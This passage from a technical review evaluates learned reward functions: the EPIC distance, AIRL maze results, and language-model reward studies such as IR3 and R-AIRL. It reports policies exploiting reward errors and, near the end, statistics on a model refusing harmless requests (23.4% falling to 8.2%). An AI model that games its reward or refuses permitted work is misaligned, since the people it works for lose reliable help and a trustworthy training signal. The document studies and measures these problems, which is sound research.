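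Agreement between rewards learned by different methods is useful evidence only if the methods don't share mistakes, and the members of an ensemble often share them. Disagreement is probably more useful, because it shows people which of the new policy's outputs to check first.

### EPIC distance

Of the substitutes for retraining, measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons takes the least compute, but the creative-writing experiments showed that a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Gleave and colleagues proposed a more demanding substitute, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy on either.

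EPIC first removes potential shaping, which alters a reward's values without altering the best policy. It replaces each reward $R$ with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are states and actions drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of state $s$, the reward for leaving $s$ falls. The average reward for leaving $s$ falls by the same amount, and the formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The last term removes any constant shift.

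EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes it as unaffected by scaling, shifting or shaping the reward, none of which changes the optimal policy.

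The coverage distribution can determine the result. In the three-state environment from the section on adversarial IRL, the learned reward depends on which action is chosen, not on where it leads. On the original transitions, the adjusted rewards correlate perfectly and the distance is 0, so a test on those transitions alone would miss the problem. If half the transitions come from the version with swapped actions, the correlation is 0 and the distance is 0.71.

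Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze task where a wall separates the agent from its goal. They learned rewards by regression on the true reward's values, from comparisons, and with two versions of AIRL, then trained fresh policies in the same maze and in one with the wall moved. They also wrote a reward by hand, called Mirage, which equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table shows returns averaged over nine training runs, and less negative is better.

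| Reward | EPIC, random policy's transitions | EPIC, expert's transitions | EPIC, mixture | In-loop return | Fresh return, same maze | Fresh return, moved wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
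| AIRL, state-action | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The AIRL rows are much better evidence of a relearning failure in IRL than Ni and colleagues' AIRL result, where the in-loop policy also did badly. Here the in-loop policies did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but fresh policies in the same maze failed. The state-action reward was negatively correlated with the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest that both rewards are reasonable on the transitions the in-loop policy takes, but not on those a fresh policy tries. The state-only result is hard to reconcile with Fu and colleagues' success on this task, and AIRL's sensitivity to tuning may partly explain the difference.

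EPIC clearly flagged both AIRL rewards but missed the problem with Mirage when tested on transitions from either the random policy or the expert. Mirage scored better than any learned reward on both sets because neither policy goes near the distant spot. Only transitions from a mixture of the two policies exposed the problem. Gleave and colleagues point out that every black-box test, including retraining, has this weakness, because it can only predict behaviour on the transitions it visits.

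They also prove that a small distance limits the loss from optimizing the wrong reward. If no transition is more than $K$ times as common under either reward's optimal policy as under the coverage distribution, the regret is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2\,D_{\text{EPIC}}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\|R\|_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. This is too loose to certify most learned rewards. If the true reward is always +1 or −1, the regret can't exceed $2/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so the bound adds information only when the distance is below $1/(8K)$. With $K = 10$ that is 0.0125, which is smaller than any learned reward's distance in the table.

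A large distance doesn't prove that a reward will fail, either. In McKinney and colleagues' 10-by-10 grid, the distance grew with long in-loop training, but the performance of fresh policies barely dropped. A reward can become wrong about many cells without changing the best route to the goal. Gleave and colleagues note that no reward distance can guarantee a loss of return in every environment. If actions had no effect, for example, all policies would earn the same return whatever reward they were trained on.

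*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first step evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Because that step draws states independently, it includes transitions that no action could produce. Errors on these are irrelevant to reuse and only add noise, whereas a developer wants to find errors on transitions that are rare but possible. EPIC is therefore best used to decide which rewards to retrain on first, and it still needs a gold reward or a stand-in.

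### Language-model rewards after reuse

Some learned rewards for language models have remained useful in a new role. In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a reward from a model's outputs before and after RLHF. The reward that explains the change is the log-ratio that DPO uses as its implicit reward. They estimated it by training a separate network to pick out the RLHF model's response to a prompt from among four responses by the original model. They then trained a new policy on this reward, starting from the same original model, Llama-2-7B, with the same PPO settings.

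They did this for five reward models and report that the new policies recovered 96% to 99% of the original gain. In their comparison of methods, the original model scored 2.15, the RLHF model 4.55 and the new policy 4.41, so the new policy recovered slightly less, 94% of the gain. Directly imitating the RLHF model's outputs recovered 68%. On average, GPT-4 preferred the new policy's answers to the RLHF model's 48% of the time.

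This is a good result for the reconstruction but an easy test of reuse. At the exact optimum, the same starting model, KL penalty and reward always give the same policy, so a reward that is accurate along the original training path should lead to the same policy. A different starting model or a longer run could leave that path. The reward also never co-adapted with a policy in training. The scores come from the reward model used in the original RLHF, so a reconstruction that copied that model's flaws would score well.

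*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses one learned reward for three purposes. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score the tokens of a model's reasoning. R-AIRL treats the policy's reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's answer, and expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors as bad. Because the critic isn't trained to separate the expert from the policy, as a GAIL discriminator is, it can still have something to distinguish after the policy has learned to write like the expert.

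In the first use, policies trained jointly with the critic beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three reward designs each time. In the second, the critic was used to pick the best of 16 answers, which improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. In the third, Fanconi and colleagues used the critic to find errors. They changed a number or an operator in a correct solution and looked for the steepest drop in the critic's score. With the best critic, the drop was within seven tokens of the change 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance.

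The training result is an in-loop score, so it can't show whether the final critic would train a fresh policy. A transfer test is more relevant to reuse. Critics trained alongside Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B chose among answers from a third model, Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by up to 13 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B was new to the critics, but the optimization was weak, because best-of-16 selection uses at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence and can only pick answers the model already produces. IR3 applied as much optimization as the original run but kept the same starting model, so neither experiment tests a new model under full-strength training.

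Choosing among another model's answers is still a useful preliminary test because it requires no training. It can also reveal differences that don't show up in the in-loop score. In one of Fanconi and colleagues' ablations, adding the corrupted expert reasoning left the in-loop policy's accuracy at 56%, but the gain from choosing among 16 answers rose from 8 points to 18. In another setting, the in-loop policy reached only 38%, compared with 70% for supervised fine-tuning, but using its critic to choose among the policy's answers could raise accuracy to 56%.

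### What a learned reward is for

How much of this testing is worthwhile depends on what the developer wants from the reward. McKinney and colleagues hold that a reward doesn't count as learned if it works only in the training loop that produced it. If they are right, anyone who claims to have learned a reward should test it by training a new policy on it. That seems fair, but reusability is a matter of degree. For example, whether the repaired insulin reward counts as learned depends on how long the developer intends to train the new policy.

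Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, want to avoid the dependence on a policy from the start by learning a reward from expert data alone. They would keep this reward as a separate object that people can inspect, correct and reuse across models. They call the present practice "Alignment Waste" because safety work on one model can't easily be transferred to the next. This criticism applies better to direct alignment algorithms such as DPO, which store preferences in the policy's weights, than to standard RLHF, which already produces a separate reward model.

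Leaving the policy out also removes a source of information about the reward's errors, because an in-loop policy exposes a mistake when it exploits it. Expert data alone doesn't directly constrain the score of behaviour that the expert never shows, which was the problem with response D in the GAIL example. Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that without negative examples such behaviour is only implicitly bad. To address this, they propose a maintenance cycle in which automated attackers search for bad behaviour that scores well, people confirm the flaws, and every correction has to pass further attacks and a set of regression tests. The attackers serve much the same purpose as a fresh policy in a retraining test, so the proposal makes optimization against the reward part of the audit.

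The proposal has very little experimental support. The paper illustrates it with a three-dimensional toy world, where an audit finds one region with wrongly high scores and a correction removes it. The paper also describes an unsolved trade-off. Simple methods that score a state by its nearest examples are easy to correct locally but work poorly on complex inputs, while deep networks handle complex inputs but may lose other things they learned when someone edits them.

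IR3 offers some evidence that editing a reward can work. Beigi and colleagues split their reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features out of many. They penalized the features that were unusually active in known exploits, then trained the RLHF model further. In one test, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of an exploit, so it can't remove exploits that nobody has noticed.

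Ibarz and colleagues keep people in the loop instead of relying on a finished reward. How practical that is depends on how much work the labels take. Their fullest schedule used 6,800 comparisons of short Atari clips per game. At an assumed five seconds each, that is about nine hours of work, and repeating it for every new agent may well take less work than auditing a reward. In the pandemic simulation, reward repair used 6,241 comparisons of entire runs in every round. At an assumed two minutes each, one round would take a person more than 200 hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated their labels partly because expert labels on that scale would be too expensive.

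Continued feedback also corrects an exploit only after the policy has started using it. In an Atari game or a simulator, the delay wastes some training time. But a policy that doses insulin for real patients could injure someone before a labeller sees the problem, so testing has to come first even if feedback continues afterwards.
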